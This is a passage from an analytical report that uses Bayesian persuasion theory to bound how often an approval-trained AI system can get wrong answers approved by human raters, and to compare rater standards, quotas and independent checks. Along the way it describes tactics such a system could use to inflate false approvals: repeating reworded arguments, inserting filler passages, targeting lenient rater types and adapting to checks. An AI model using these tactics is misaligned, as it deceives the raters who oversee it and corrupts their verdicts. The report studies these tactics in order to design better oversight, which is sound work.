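We have so far assumed that the system can identify its correct answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle a less informed sender, as described earlier, by treating the sender's best available test as the state. The rater's belief that an answer is correct can then never exceed the system's confidence in its most confident group of answers. A stricter threshold can therefore lead the rater to reject correct answers, even if evidence takes no effort to produce.

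Suppose that the best a system can do is sort its answers into a strong group, 90% of which are correct, and a weak group, 10% of which are correct. For 30% of all answers to be correct, 25 in every 100 must be strong and 75 weak. The rater's belief can land anywhere between 10% and 90% but not outside that range. The concave closure therefore starts from a payoff of 0 at belief 0.1 instead of at belief 0, and rises in a straight line to 1 at belief *t*. Its height at the prior is

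*A* = (*p* − 0.1)/(*t* − 0.1),

for any *t* from 30% to 90%. A share 1 − *t* of these approvals are wrong. Above 90%, no justification is good enough, and the rater approves nothing.

| Standard, *t* | Approved | Wrong and approved | Correct but rejected | Right verdicts | Right verdicts if the system were fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% | 78% | 80% |
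| 75% | 31% | 8% | 7% | 85% | 90% |
| 90% | 25% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% | 97% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 30% | 70% | 98% |

The right-verdict columns are for a rater who counts both errors equally. As the standard rises to 90%, she loses a few correct answers, because the system has to leave more weak answers out of the approved group and some of those are correct. But she avoids many more wrong approvals than that. At 95% she is back to rejecting everything, so the wrong-approval share of zero is misleading unless the correct answers she rejected are also counted.

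Her best standard equals the probability that the system's most confident answers are correct. That is 60% for the system in the previous section, and under a 75% guideline she would approve none of its answers. The two systems have the same overall correctness rate *p*, so a guideline writer can't choose the best standard from *p* alone.

### Standards for a system of unknown ability

We can't rely on the system to report how much it knows if it gains from approvals. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) considers a threshold of 50% and a sender whose tests are equally accurate in both states, which here are correct and wrong answers. If 30% of answers are correct, a test that is right 70% of the time would flag 42 answers in 100 as good, and half of those would be correct. A test that is right 90% of the time would flag 34, and a perfect test only 30. If the receiver always made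 the best use of the sender's most accurate test, more capable senders would get fewer approvals, so they would do better to hide their ability and present the weaker test.

Gan and Li assume that a more capable sender can run every test that a less capable one can, and that the receiver can verify any test once the sender reveals it. They show that the receiver's best commitment is a quota with a minimum standard. She promises a fixed approval rate to any sender whose evidence can raise her confidence to 50%. She approves the most convincing cases first until she fills the quota, and never approves a case below 50%. A sender whose best test is too weak to reach 50% gets no approvals. Since the others all get the same approval rate, none gains by hiding a better test.

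Gan and Li's result also covers the two systems above, because the system with 90% answers can imitate the one with 60% answers by mixing 15 weak answers into its 25 strong ones. The following comparison is this report's own calculation from their model. It assumes that the guideline writer thinks the two systems are equally likely, and it again counts both errors equally.

| Rule | Right verdicts, strong answers 60% correct | Right verdicts, strong answers 90% correct | Average |
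|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at 60% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Approve at 90% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Approve the best 25 in 100, none below 50% | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |

The quota works best because it lets the rater approve the better system's 25 strong answers without shutting out the weaker system. But this depends on Gan and Li's fragile assumption that an indifferent sender does what is best for the receiver. The better system is indifferent here because it gets 25 approvals whether it reveals its 25 strong answers or mixes them indistinguishably with 25 weak ones and lets the rater pick half at random. If it mixes them, only 70% of her verdicts are right.

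In *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023), the sender has a reason to be informative because it shares the receiver's payoff to some extent. It also has a bias toward certain actions, which may be large and which the receiver doesn't know. In one example, a chief executive has to cut staff and relies on division managers to evaluate their own people. If she fixes the cut at 10% of each division, a manager can't protect the size of his team, so his remaining interest in the firm leads him to identify the right people to cut. An AI system trained only on approval may have no such interest, in which case a quota limits how often its answers are approved without making it more informative.

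Bergemann and colleagues judge each rule by its worst-case regret, the most the receiver could lose compared with knowing the sender's aims and abilities from the start. Approving whenever belief reaches the indifference point has a worst-case regret equal to the whole value of full information, which in the running example is the difference between 70% and 100% right verdicts. They also examine "shoot-the-agent" rules, which punish any sender who withholds information. These work if the receiver knows exactly what the sender can reveal, but can cause large losses if she doesn't, as the 95% standard did in the example. Under their assumptions, the rule with the least worst-case regret is always a quota, set so that the possible loss from approving too few equals the possible loss from approving too many.

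### Raters with different thresholds

Real raters don't all have the same threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by averaging. If the sender doesn't know which kind of receiver it will face, its payoff at each belief is the chance that the receiver would act as it wants at that belief. The highest approval rate is then the concave closure of this averaged payoff at the prior. (Here each answer goes to one rater chosen at random. Panels that vote on one answer need a different calculation.)

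Suppose that a share *s* of raters approve at a belief of 80% and the rest approve at 50%. The system's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 50%, 1 − *s* from 50% up to 80%, and 1 from 80% upward. If *p* is 30%, the system can bring raters to a belief of 50% on up to 60% of answers. Only the lenient raters approve those answers, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 − *s*). The system can instead bring raters to 80% on up to 37.5% of answers, which all raters approve, for an expected payoff of 0.375. Aiming for 80% is better when *s* exceeds 37.5%.

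| Strict raters, *s* | Belief that maximizes approvals | Approved | Wrong and approved | Highest possible *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 50% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 80% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 18% |
| 75% or more | 80% | 37.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

As the share of strict raters rises from 30% to 40%, wrong approvals fall by almost two-thirds, mostly in a sudden drop at 37.5%. The lenient raters benefit most. At 30%, the system ignores the strict raters, and the lenient ones see justifications that leave them 50% confident that an answer is right and gain nothing from them. At 40%, everyone sees justifications that raise their confidence to 80%, and 92.5% of the lenient raters' verdicts are right even though their threshold hasn't changed.

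However, this drop depends on the system's objective. The last column gives the ceiling for a system that gains only from wrong approvals. Such a system targets the lenient raters until 75% of raters are strict, because a belief of 50% allows one wrong answer for every correct one, while a belief of 80% allows only one for every four. With 40% strict raters, it can still get 18% of all answers wrongly approved. That 18% is the bound that holds whatever objective the system has learned, while 7.5% is a prediction about a system that maximizes approval.

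Both figures also assume that the system can't tell the raters apart. If it could, it would treat each kind of rater as a separate persuasion problem, aiming for 50% with the lenient ones and 80% with the strict ones. With 40% strict raters, *W* would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 7.5%, or 21%, nearly three times what an approval-maximizer achieves without knowing who is reading. Information about raters in the prompt, or a writing style that reveals which kind they are, could therefore undo the protection that strict raters give to lenient ones.

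The same method works for any spread of thresholds. Let *F*(μ) be the share of raters who would approve at belief μ. Then *A* is at most *p* times the maximum of *F*(μ)/μ, and *W* is at most *p* times the maximum of *F*(μ)(1 − μ)/μ. The system can reach each limit if *p* is no higher than the belief at which its maximum occurs.

Spreading thresholds smoothly across raters can greatly reduce wrong approvals. Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. An approval-maximizer's payoff is then 0 for beliefs up to 50% and rises in a straight line to 1 at certainty. This payoff is convex, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is optimal for a sender with a convex payoff. The approval-maximizer therefore does best by marking every wrong answer as wrong, which gets 30% of answers approved, all of them correct. If all raters had the average threshold of 75%, it would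 get 10% of all answers wrongly approved. Under the even spread, a system that gains only from wrong approvals could still get about 5% of all answers wrongly approved, by raising raters' belief to 71%.

An organization could create this spread on purpose by drawing a random standard for each answer after the system has written its justification. The drawback is lower accuracy when the system is unsure. With the 90% and 10% groups from before, some of the random standards are too high for even the strong answers, and a rater who weighs both kinds of error equally gives the right verdict 86% of the time, compared with 90% under a fixed standard of 90%. But accuracy doesn't collapse as it does under a fixed standard of 95%.

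### When the system does not know the threshold

These calculations all assume that the system knows either the threshold or how thresholds are distributed. If it misjudges them, underestimating is much worse than overestimating. In Robertson's model, a prosecutor who underestimates the judge's loss aversion wins no convictions, because report *g* never makes her sure enough. One who overestimates it still wins convictions, but fewer than he could have. With raters, a system that aims for 50% when the threshold is 80% gets no answers approved, while one that aims for 80% when the threshold is 50% gets 37.5% approved instead of 60%.

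In *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) study how well a sender can do without knowing the threshold. Their sender knows only that the receiver likes adopting more when the state is better, which here means that the rater prefers approving correct answers to approving wrong ones. They measure regret as the approval rate the sender could have achieved by knowing the threshold, minus the rate it gets. When the best state has a prior probability of at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, the smallest worst-case regret that any signal can guarantee is also 1/*e*. The running example's prior of 30% falls in this range.

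The system achieves this by hedging. It draws a group size *a* at random between 37% and 100% of all answers, with smaller sizes more likely (the density is 1/*a*). It then fills the group with all the correct answers and enough wrong ones to reach that size, and attaches a justification that reveals what share of the group is correct. The rater then believes an answer in the group is correct with probability *p*/*a*, which ranges from 30% to 82%. This requires a continuum of justifications, whereas two are enough if the system knows the threshold.

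A rater with threshold *t* approves whenever the group is no larger than *p*/*t*. Summing over the possible group sizes gives an approval rate of *p*/*t* − 1/*e*, as long as *t* is no higher than 82%. At a threshold of 50%, the rater approves 23% of answers instead of 60%, and about 8.5% of all answers are wrong and approved instead of 30%. At a threshold of 80%, the approval rate is under 1%. The hedge therefore protects the system against missing a lenient rater, but gives up almost all approvals from strict ones.

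A more cautious system would be honest. If the threshold could be as high as 100%, only certainty is sure to win approval, so full disclosure is the only signal that gets all 30 correct answers approved whatever the rater requires. A system that minimizes regret would therefore signal quite differently from a cautious one, and Babichenko and colleagues' results don't show which of the two a trained system would resemble.

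The ceilings *p*/*t* and *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* hold whatever the system knows about the rater, because the counting argument does not depend on that knowledge. Keeping the threshold secret can only lower the rate of wrong approvals, and it stops helping once the system has learned the threshold from its record of approvals and rejections.

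## Allowing for rater skepticism

A skeptical rater might seem certain to approve fewer wrong answers than the ceiling allows, but that depends on what makes her skeptical. She may know that the system is built to win approval, she may start out doubting its answers, or she may give its justifications little weight. Knowing the system's aim does not lower the ceiling. Doubting the answers or discounting the justifications does, though either can also lead her to reject correct answers. (Demanding more certainty before approving is a change in *t*, covered above.)

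### Knowing that the system wants approval

A rater who knows the signal gains nothing from also knowing that the system wants approval, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge gains nothing from knowing the prosecutor's aim. When she works out that an answer with a clean derivation is 50% likely to be correct, she has already accounted for the wrong answers that come with clean derivations. If she lowered that probability because the system wants approval, she would be counting those wrong answers twice.

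Awareness does help a rater who would otherwise be naive. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are correct and all 100 carry clean derivations, but she thinks that only one wrong answer in ten does. She gives each answer an 81% chance of being correct and approves them all, including the 70 wrong ones. If she realizes that a system trained for approval would attach clean derivations to everything, she lowers her estimate to 30% and rejects them all, like the earlier rater facing a system without commitment.

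### The critical likelihood ratio

A rater needs more evidence to approve an answer if they have a low prior or respond weakly to justifications. We can measure this evidence by a justification's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the justification is to accompany a correct answer than a wrong one. In the running example, the clean derivation accompanies every correct answer and 3/7 of the wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3.

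Suppose that a rater approves only justifications with a likelihood ratio of at least *L*, her critical likelihood ratio. Each justification she approves is then at least *L* times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. Adding up over all of them, the share of correct answers that she approves is at least *L* times *b*, the share of wrong answers that she approves. The first share can't exceed 100%, so

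*b* ≤ 1/*L*.

Neither *p* nor *t* appears in this rule, so a rater who requires a ratio of 10 approves at most a tenth of the wrong answers, whether the system is usually right or usually wrong. If *L* is 1 or less, the rule sets no limit.

For a rater who follows Bayes's rule, *L* depends on her threshold and on her own prior, *q*, which may differ from the true correctness rate *p*. Her posterior odds are her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and she approves when they reach the odds of *t*. Therefore

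*L* = odds(*t*)/odds(*q*).

When *q* equals *p*, 1/*L* is odds(*p*)/odds(*t*), the false-approval rate derived earlier. When *q* differs from *p*, the ceiling on *W* is (1 − *p*)/*L*, as long as *L* is at least 1.

The rule holds only if the rater perceives the likelihood ratio correctly. The naive rater above needed a ratio of 7/3 and thought the clean derivation had a ratio of 10, but its true ratio was 1. Alonso and Câmara (2016) state the same condition explicitly in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*. Their sender and receiver disagree about how likely each state is, but they agree on how likely each result is in each state.

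### When the rater's prior is wrong

Suppose that 60% of a system's answers are correct but the rater believes that only 30% are, and she approves an answer when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be correct. With an accurate prior she would approve everything, and *W* would be 40%. With her low prior, *L* is 7/3, so the system can get at most 3/7 of its wrong answers approved, and *W* falls to 17%.

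Out of every 100 answers, she still approves all 60 correct ones, so 83% of her verdicts are right instead of 60%. She believes half of the answers she approves are correct, when 78% are. Her mistake has the same effect as a guideline that makes a calibrated rater approve an answer only when she is at least 78% sure it is correct.

A rater who overestimates the share of correct answers can be persuaded to approve more wrong ones. If 30% of answers are correct and the rater believes that 50% are, *L* is 1, so even an uninformative justification is enough. The system can then get every answer approved, which makes *W* 70%. This exceeds both the 30% ceiling for a rater who knows the true rate and the 50% limit for any calibrated rater with this threshold.

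| Rater's prior, *q* | Wrong answers approved, *b* | *W* if 30% of answers are correct | *W* if 60% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 43% | 30% | 17.1% |
| 40% | 67% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 70% | 40% |

In every row, *W* is lower for the more accurate system. With a shared prior, *W* rose with accuracy until *p* reached *t*, and the table shows that the rater's growing confidence caused that rise. Suppose a system improves from 30% to 45% correct. If the rater learns of the improvement, the ceiling on *W* rises from 30% to 45%. If she still believes that 30% of answers are correct, the ceiling falls to 24%. In both cases she approves every correct answer when the system uses its best signal, so accurate news of the improvement can make her verdicts worse.

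Alonso and Câmara give a general formula for converting one side's posterior into the other's. With two states, the rater's posterior odds equal the calibrated posterior odds multiplied by odds(*q*)/odds(*p*), whatever the signal. Because each calibrated belief corresponds to exactly one rater belief, they conclude that disagreement gives the sender no new ways to persuade.

Disagreement does make the rater see each justification more or less often than she expects. In the 60% example, she expects clean derivations on 60% of answers but sees them on 77%. Her beliefs then average 39%, above her prior of 30%, so Bayes plausibility fails for her beliefs, though it still holds for calibrated ones.

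Alonso and Câmara call the receiver a skeptic if the sender would do better with a receiver who shared the sender's prior, and a believer otherwise. They show that when there are three or more states and the receiver's action equals her average estimate, the sender almost always gains from some signal, even if the receiver is a believer.

In their example, a new policy is worth 1, 1.5 or 2 to a government agency. The politician behind it gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, while the bureaucrat who must carry it out gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. His effort equals the value he expects, 1.7. The politician thinks he is far too hopeful and expects full disclosure to lower his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can run a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it isn't, his estimate rises to 1.83. She thinks this has a 90% chance of happening, so she expects an average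 effort of 1.8.

The same could happen to a rater who scores answers by expected quality instead of approving or rejecting them. No signal can change her average score if her prior is right, but if it is wrong, a system can raise that average even when she already overrates its work.

*Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) similarly finds that a naive receiver tends to lose when he overestimates how often he and the sender want the same action, and to gain when he underestimates it. The rater and the sender both want approval when the answer is correct, so a rater who overestimates accuracy tends to lose.

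### Under- and overreaction to justifications

Even a rater with an accurate prior can respond too weakly or too strongly to what she reads. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the concave-closure method to many such errors. The extension applies when the receiver's belief is a fixed function of the correct posterior. For a rater, this means that her belief depends only on how likely the justification is given a correct answer relative to a wrong one, and not on its wording or the other justifications she might have seen.

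We then plot the system's payoff against the correct posterior and draw the closure as before. If stronger evidence always raises the rater's belief, she approves whenever the correct posterior is at least some threshold *t*\*, and the earlier formulas hold with *t*\* in place of *t*.

In a common model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, the receiver raises the likelihood ratio to a power β before applying Bayes's rule. She underreacts when β is below 1 and overreacts when it is above 1. Her critical likelihood ratio becomes

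*L* = [odds(*t*)/odds(*q*)]^(1/β).

For a rater with a threshold of 50% who knows that 30% of answers are correct, this gives the following ceilings.

| Power, β | Critical likelihood ratio, *L* | Wrong answers approved, *b* | Wrong and approved, *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29.6 | 3% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 18% | 13% |
| 1 (Bayesian) | 2.3 | 43% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 65% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 81% | 57% |

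A system may be able to make a rater overreact by repeating itself. De Clippel and Zhang point out that a receiver who treats *K* copies of the same evidence as independent behaves as if β were *K*. Four rewordings of one argument could raise the ceiling on *W* from 30% to 57% for a rater who counts them as four arguments. De Clippel and Zhang also cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a sender with enough correlated signals can get close to its best possible payoff from such a receiver, which here means approval of every answer.

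Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use a different model of underreaction, motivated by evidence that people underweight algorithmic advice. Their receiver moves only a fraction *f* of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. With an accurate prior, she approves once the correct posterior reaches

*t*\* = *p* + (*t* − *p*)/*f*.

If *f* is one half in the running example, *t*\* is 70%. The system can then get 43% of its answers approved, and *W* is 13%, the same as under a power of 0.5. But the two models differ for raters who respond more weakly. A rater with a small β will still approve if the likelihood ratio is high enough. In Pan and colleagues' model, a rater whose *f* is below (*t* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), or 29% here, can never reach the 50% she needs to approve, even if she sees proof that the answer is correct.

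### Neglecting the base rate

Grether's model has a second parameter, α, the power to which the receiver raises her prior odds. When α is below 1 she underweights the prior, an error that psychologists call base-rate neglect. She approves when

odds(*p*)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β ≥ odds(*t*).

When α is 0, the rater ignores the prior completely. At a threshold of 50%, she then approves any justification with a likelihood ratio of 1 or more, including one that carries no information. Every wrong answer can be approved, so the bound disappears and *W* is 70% when 30% of answers are correct.

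Some protection remains at a higher threshold. With *t* at 75% and β at 1, a rater who ignores the base rate needs a likelihood ratio of 3, so *W* is at most 23%, compared with 10% for a calibrated rater. When the system is accurate, ignoring the base rate can make a rater more skeptical than a calibrated one. If 80% of answers are correct, the calibrated rater approves everything, including the 20% that are wrong, while the rater who ignores the base rate still needs a ratio of 3 and wrongly approves at most 6.7% of answers.

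Partial neglect raises the ceiling less. At a threshold of 50%, only the ratio of α to β matters, so halving α alone has the same effect as doubling β alone: either raises the ceiling on *W* from 30% to 46%. If a rater halves both, underweighting the prior and the justification equally, the ceiling stays at the Bayesian 30%.

Base-rate neglect also lets the system get more wrong answers approved by spreading its justification over several passages. Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, studies a receiver who updates in several steps and neglects her current belief each time. If α is 0.5, one passage of filler raises a rater's belief that an answer is correct from 30% to 40%, and a second raises it to 45%. A persuasive passage placed after them doesn't have to raise her belief as far. With β at 1, the system can get 46% of all answers wrongly approved without filler, 57%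 after one filler passage and 63% after two.

Kobayashi shows that with enough steps, the sender's payoff comes arbitrarily close to 1 for any prior below 50%. He considers this too extreme to be natural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different model of updating. If the receiver misjudges only the likelihoods (α = 1), the sender gains nothing by splitting the evidence into steps.

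### Inexact verdicts and learned priors

The optimal signal leaves the rater exactly at her threshold, so a small error can change her verdict. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with an apple seller whose signal barely persuades a buyer with a prior of 33.3%. If the buyer's prior were 32%, he would never buy.

Yang and Zhang therefore let the receiver choose any action whose expected payoff is within some margin of the best. Suppose a rater scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and tolerates an expected loss of 0.1. She might approve at any belief from 45% upward and reject at any belief up to 55%. A cautious system would aim just above 55%, which gives a *W* of about 24.5% in the running example. A safe upper bound uses 45% instead, which gives 36.7%. This bound also covers a rater with a threshold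 of 50% whose beliefs may be up to five percentage points too high.

Yang and Zhang also give examples with two actions and three states in which a sender that only recommends actions gets at most half the payoff available with richer signals. An evaluation that distinguishes correct answers, minor errors and serious errors has three states, so two kinds of justification may no longer be enough.

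Mistaken priors often come from the way raters learn them. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, asks what a new prosecutor can infer from a court's 40% conviction rate. If the judges convict whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, then at least half of the convicted defendants are guilty, and at most half of the acquitted are. The share of all defendants who are guilty could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

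A rater who consults her own approval record has the same difficulty. In the running example she approves 60% of answers, which is consistent with a correctness rate from 30% to 80%. If she takes 60% as the system's accuracy, her new prior is above her threshold, and the system can get everything approved, including the 70% of answers that are wrong. Her record then shows 100% approval, which seems to confirm that the system is excellent. To learn *p*, she needs answers that someone has checked.

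Raters who check a small sample can still misestimate *p*. If half of them estimate it at 20% and half at 40%, the average is the true 30%, but a system that can tell the two groups apart gets 32% of all answers wrongly approved. This happens because the raters who overestimate *p* add more wrong approvals than those who underestimate it remove.

Uncertainty on the system's side has the opposite effect. Rosenthal's prosecutor, who doesn't know the prior, gets the best guaranteed conviction rate by designing for the lowest one that fits the record. At 20%, that means recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. If a system did the same when 30% of answers were correct, raters would wrongly approve 17.5% of all answers instead of 30%. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) likewise finds that a sender who plans for the least favorable prior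 hedges, and that a signal with two results is still enough.

### When skepticism costs correct answers

In most of these examples, skepticism has not led the rater to reject correct answers, because the system knew how skeptical she was and could supply whatever evidence she required. If either condition fails, she starts to reject correct answers.

The strongest evidence a system can provide depends on how well it separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. In the earlier example, where strong answers are 60% correct and weak ones are 10% correct, knowing that an answer is strong gives a likelihood ratio of 3.5. A rater with a threshold of 50% and a prior below 22% needs stronger evidence than that, so she approves none of this system's answers. With an accurate prior of 30%, she would have approved 25 correct answers for every 100 answers the system gave. The better system, whose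 strong answers are 90% correct, can provide a ratio of 21, so she rejects all of its answers only if her prior is below about 5%.

A rater who responds too weakly may reject everything, even when the system has proof. The following table uses Pan and colleagues' model with a fully informed system, meaning one that knows *f*. It weights both kinds of error equally.

| Fraction of the correct update, *f* | Correct and approved | Wrong and approved | Right verdicts |
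|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 13% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

As the rater's responses weaken, her verdicts improve until they are almost perfect, and then all the benefit disappears. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern in an example where a consumer decides whether to buy a product. A moderate bias against the product forces the seller to recommend it only when it suits the consumer well, which can make her purchases as good as if she were fully informed, but with a stronger bias she never buys.

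Presenting evidence in several steps may recover some of the lost approvals. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender gains from persuading this kind of conservative receiver repeatedly. If *f* is 0.25, one proof raises the rater's belief only from 30% to 47.5%, but a second raises it to 61%, enough for her to approve. The system could also use the extra steps to win approval for some wrong answers.

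The system must also adapt to the rater. If it keeps using a signal designed for a Bayesian rater, a rater with *f* at 0.5 is only 40% confident in an answer after seeing a clean derivation, and so rejects all 100 answers, including the 30 correct ones. Pan and colleagues study how a sender can learn *f* from the receiver's actions. As with an unknown threshold, evidence that is too weak hurts the sender far more than evidence that is too strong, so their method starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps.

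They measure the sender's total loss compared with knowing *f* from the start, which grows only as fast as log log *T* over *T* rounds, and prove that no method can do better in general. Hidden skepticism, such as a secret threshold, therefore gives little lasting protection, but the rater wouldn't lose many correct answers while the system learned.

### Seeing how hard a question is

If a rater can see how hard a question is before she reads the justification, she can vary her skepticism by using a different prior for each level of difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the system is right on 60% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Overall, 30% of its answers are correct, as in the running example.

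| | Difficulty hidden | Difficulty visible |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, *A* | 60% | 50% |
| Correct and approved | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong and approved, *W* | 30% | 20% |
| Right verdicts | 70% | 80% |

When the rater can't see how hard a question is, the system can use its correct answers to easy questions to get wrong answers to hard ones approved. When she can see it, she rejects every answer to a hard question because she knows it is wrong. She still approves every answer to an easy question, because her prior that it is correct is already above 50%.

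Visible difficulty can't raise the ceiling. If the rater can see difficulty, the highest approval rate is the average of the concave closure's heights at the separate priors. Because the closure is concave, that average is never greater than its height at the average prior. The ceiling on *W* is also a concave function of *p*, so it can't rise either.

Showing raters how difficult a question is lowers the ceiling on approval only if the priors for easy and hard questions fall on opposite sides of the raters' threshold. If the threshold were 50% and the system were right on 40% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, its highest approval rates would be 80% and 40%, which average to 60%, the same as when difficulty is hidden. For raters with this threshold, labels help only if they separate questions the system usually gets right from questions it usually gets wrong.

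## Adding independent checks and more raters

So far the rater has judged each answer using only her prior and the system's justification. She may also be able to run the code, look up a source, or vote on the answer with colleagues. Extra evidence and raters can reduce wrong approvals, but a system that adapts to them can cancel much of the benefit, and a majority vote can approve more wrong answers than a single rater would.

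### A check that catches some wrong answers

Suppose that the rater's own check catches a wrong answer with probability *d* and never flags a correct one. (Studies of people checking answers under time limits can put a figure on *d*.) She rejects every flagged answer, so any wrong answer she approves must have passed the check. Wrong approvals therefore can't exceed (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of all answers. The counting argument also still applies, because it requires only that her beliefs match the facts, wherever her evidence comes from. Together these limits give

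*W* = min(*p*(1 − *t*)/*t*, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

In the running example, suppose the check catches half of all wrong answers. Without a check, the system attached clean derivations to 30 wrong answers in every 100. If it still did so, the check would catch 15 of them and *W* would fall to 15%. But an answer with a clean derivation that passed the check would then be 67% likely to be correct, which is more than the rater needs to approve it. The system can therefore attach clean derivations to 60 wrong answers. The check catches 30 of these, the other 30 pass along with the 30 correct answers, and *W* returns to 30%.

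This stops working when the system runs out of wrong answers. At a *d* of 57%, all 70 wrong answers carry clean derivations and 30 of them pass, so only a higher *d* lowers the ceiling. In general, *d* must exceed 1 − *b*, where *b* is the false-approval rate without a check. This means the check must catch a larger share of wrong answers than the rater would already have rejected based on the justifications. For a rater with a 90% threshold, the check must catch more than 95% of wrong answers. If the system is right often enough that the rater would approve everything unread, any check helps.

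Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when the judge sees report *g*, even a little more information would make her better off. This holds while the prosecutor's signal stays the same. But once the system adapts to a check with *d* at 50%, the rater judges 70% of answers correctly, the same share as without the check.

She does better if she doesn't relax after a passed check. Suppose that she approves an answer only if the justification alone makes it at least *t* likely to be correct and the check then finds nothing wrong. The system gains nothing by recommending more wrong answers, and the ceiling becomes

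*W* = (1 − *d*) × min(*p*(1 − *t*)/*t*, 1 − *p*).

| Wrong answers caught, *d* | Wrong answers with clean derivations if she relaxes (of 70) | *W* if she relaxes | *W* if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 43 | 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 60 | 30% | 15% |
| 57% | 70 | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 70 | 14% | 6% |
| 95% | 70 | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Refusing to relax works like the strict guideline discussed earlier. With *d* at 50%, the rater approves only answers that are at least 67% likely to be correct, and she has to reject some she would rather approve. An organization could get the same effect by having one person judge the justification and another run the check, as long as the first doesn't count on the second to catch her mistakes.

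The last column also assumes that the system can't predict which errors the check will miss. If it could, it would attach its 30 clean derivations to those wrong answers. With *d* at 50%, the check misses 35 wrong answers, so *W* would return to 30% even for the rater who doesn't relax.

### Noisy checks

Real checks also raise false alarms. Kamenica and Gentzkow's averaging method for raters with different thresholds also handles this case. The payoff at each belief is now the probability that the rater approves after taking her private information into account.

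Suppose her check is right 80% of the time, for correct and wrong answers alike. A pass multiplies her odds that the answer is correct by 4, and a fail divides them by 4. With a threshold of 50%, if the justification leaves her belief below 20%, she rejects regardless of the check. If it leaves her belief at 80% or above, she approves regardless, and in between she follows the check. The payoff now has two jumps instead of a single jump from 0 to 1. It jumps from 0 to 32% at a belief of 20%, climbs to 68% as her belief approaches 80%, and jumps to 100% at 80%. The closure runs in straight lines from zero through the tops of the two jumps, and its height at the prior of 30% is 43%.

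To get this approval rate, the system leaves her 20% sure of five-sixths of the answers and 80% sure of the rest. *W* is then 17%, and she also rejects a ninth of the correct answers. Unlike the prosecutor's signal, the best signal here never reveals that an answer is certainly wrong. When an answer from the stronger group passes the check, she is 94% sure of it instead of barely willing to approve. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the rule that a persuaded receiver is left indifferent can fail when the receiver has private information.

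Her verdicts are right 80% of the time, the same as if she followed the check and ignored the justifications. With the check that has no false alarms, an optimally persuasive system also makes her no more accurate than the check alone would.

### Checks that cost effort

A rater who has to pay for a check, in time or money, will run it only when she is unsure enough. Suppose that she scores 1 for a right verdict and that a perfect check costs *c*, which is less than 0.5. She approves without checking only if the chance of being wrong is at most *c*. If the system leaves her less sure than that, she either rejects the answer or checks it and approves it only if it is correct. Her effective threshold is therefore 1 − *c*, and the ceiling is

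*W* = *pc*/(1 − *c*).

In the running example, *W* is 20% when checking costs 0.4 and 3.3% when it costs 0.1. The rater never checks, because the system gives her just enough evidence to stop her from doing so, but having the option still lowers the ceiling.

*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) proves a much more general version. The receiver sees the sender's evidence and can then acquire more information at a cost proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty. The sender's evidence is free. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver acquires nothing further, because the sender can include in its own signal whatever she would have gone on to learn.

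Their formulas give a simple result for the running example, though the calculation is not in their paper. If uncertainty is measured by entropy and checking lowers the rater's payoff by λ for each unit of uncertainty removed, she stops wanting to check once her belief reaches 1/(1 + *e*^(−1/λ)), and *W* is *p* × *e*^(−1/λ). At a λ of 1, settling a 50–50 question completely would lower her payoff by 0.69, more than the 0.5 she would gain from knowing the answer. The system still has to raise her belief to 73%, and *W* falls from 30% to 11%.

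Making checking easier never benefits the sender in this model. With two states and two actions, it never hurts the receiver either, provided that the sender gains from persuasion and setting aside some cases of indifference. With more actions, it can hurt her. In one example, the receiver picks one of five actions from −2 to 2 and moves to the extremes once she is confident, while the sender wants her to stay at −1 or 1. The sender therefore keeps her somewhat unsure. As checking gets easier, he has to reveal less to stop her from investigating, and she ends up worse informed. He reveals everything only when checking becomes very easy. A rater who grades answers on a scale could face this problem.

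Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, find that cheaper checking can hurt receivers even with two states and two actions. Their model differs from Matysková and Montes's in three ways:

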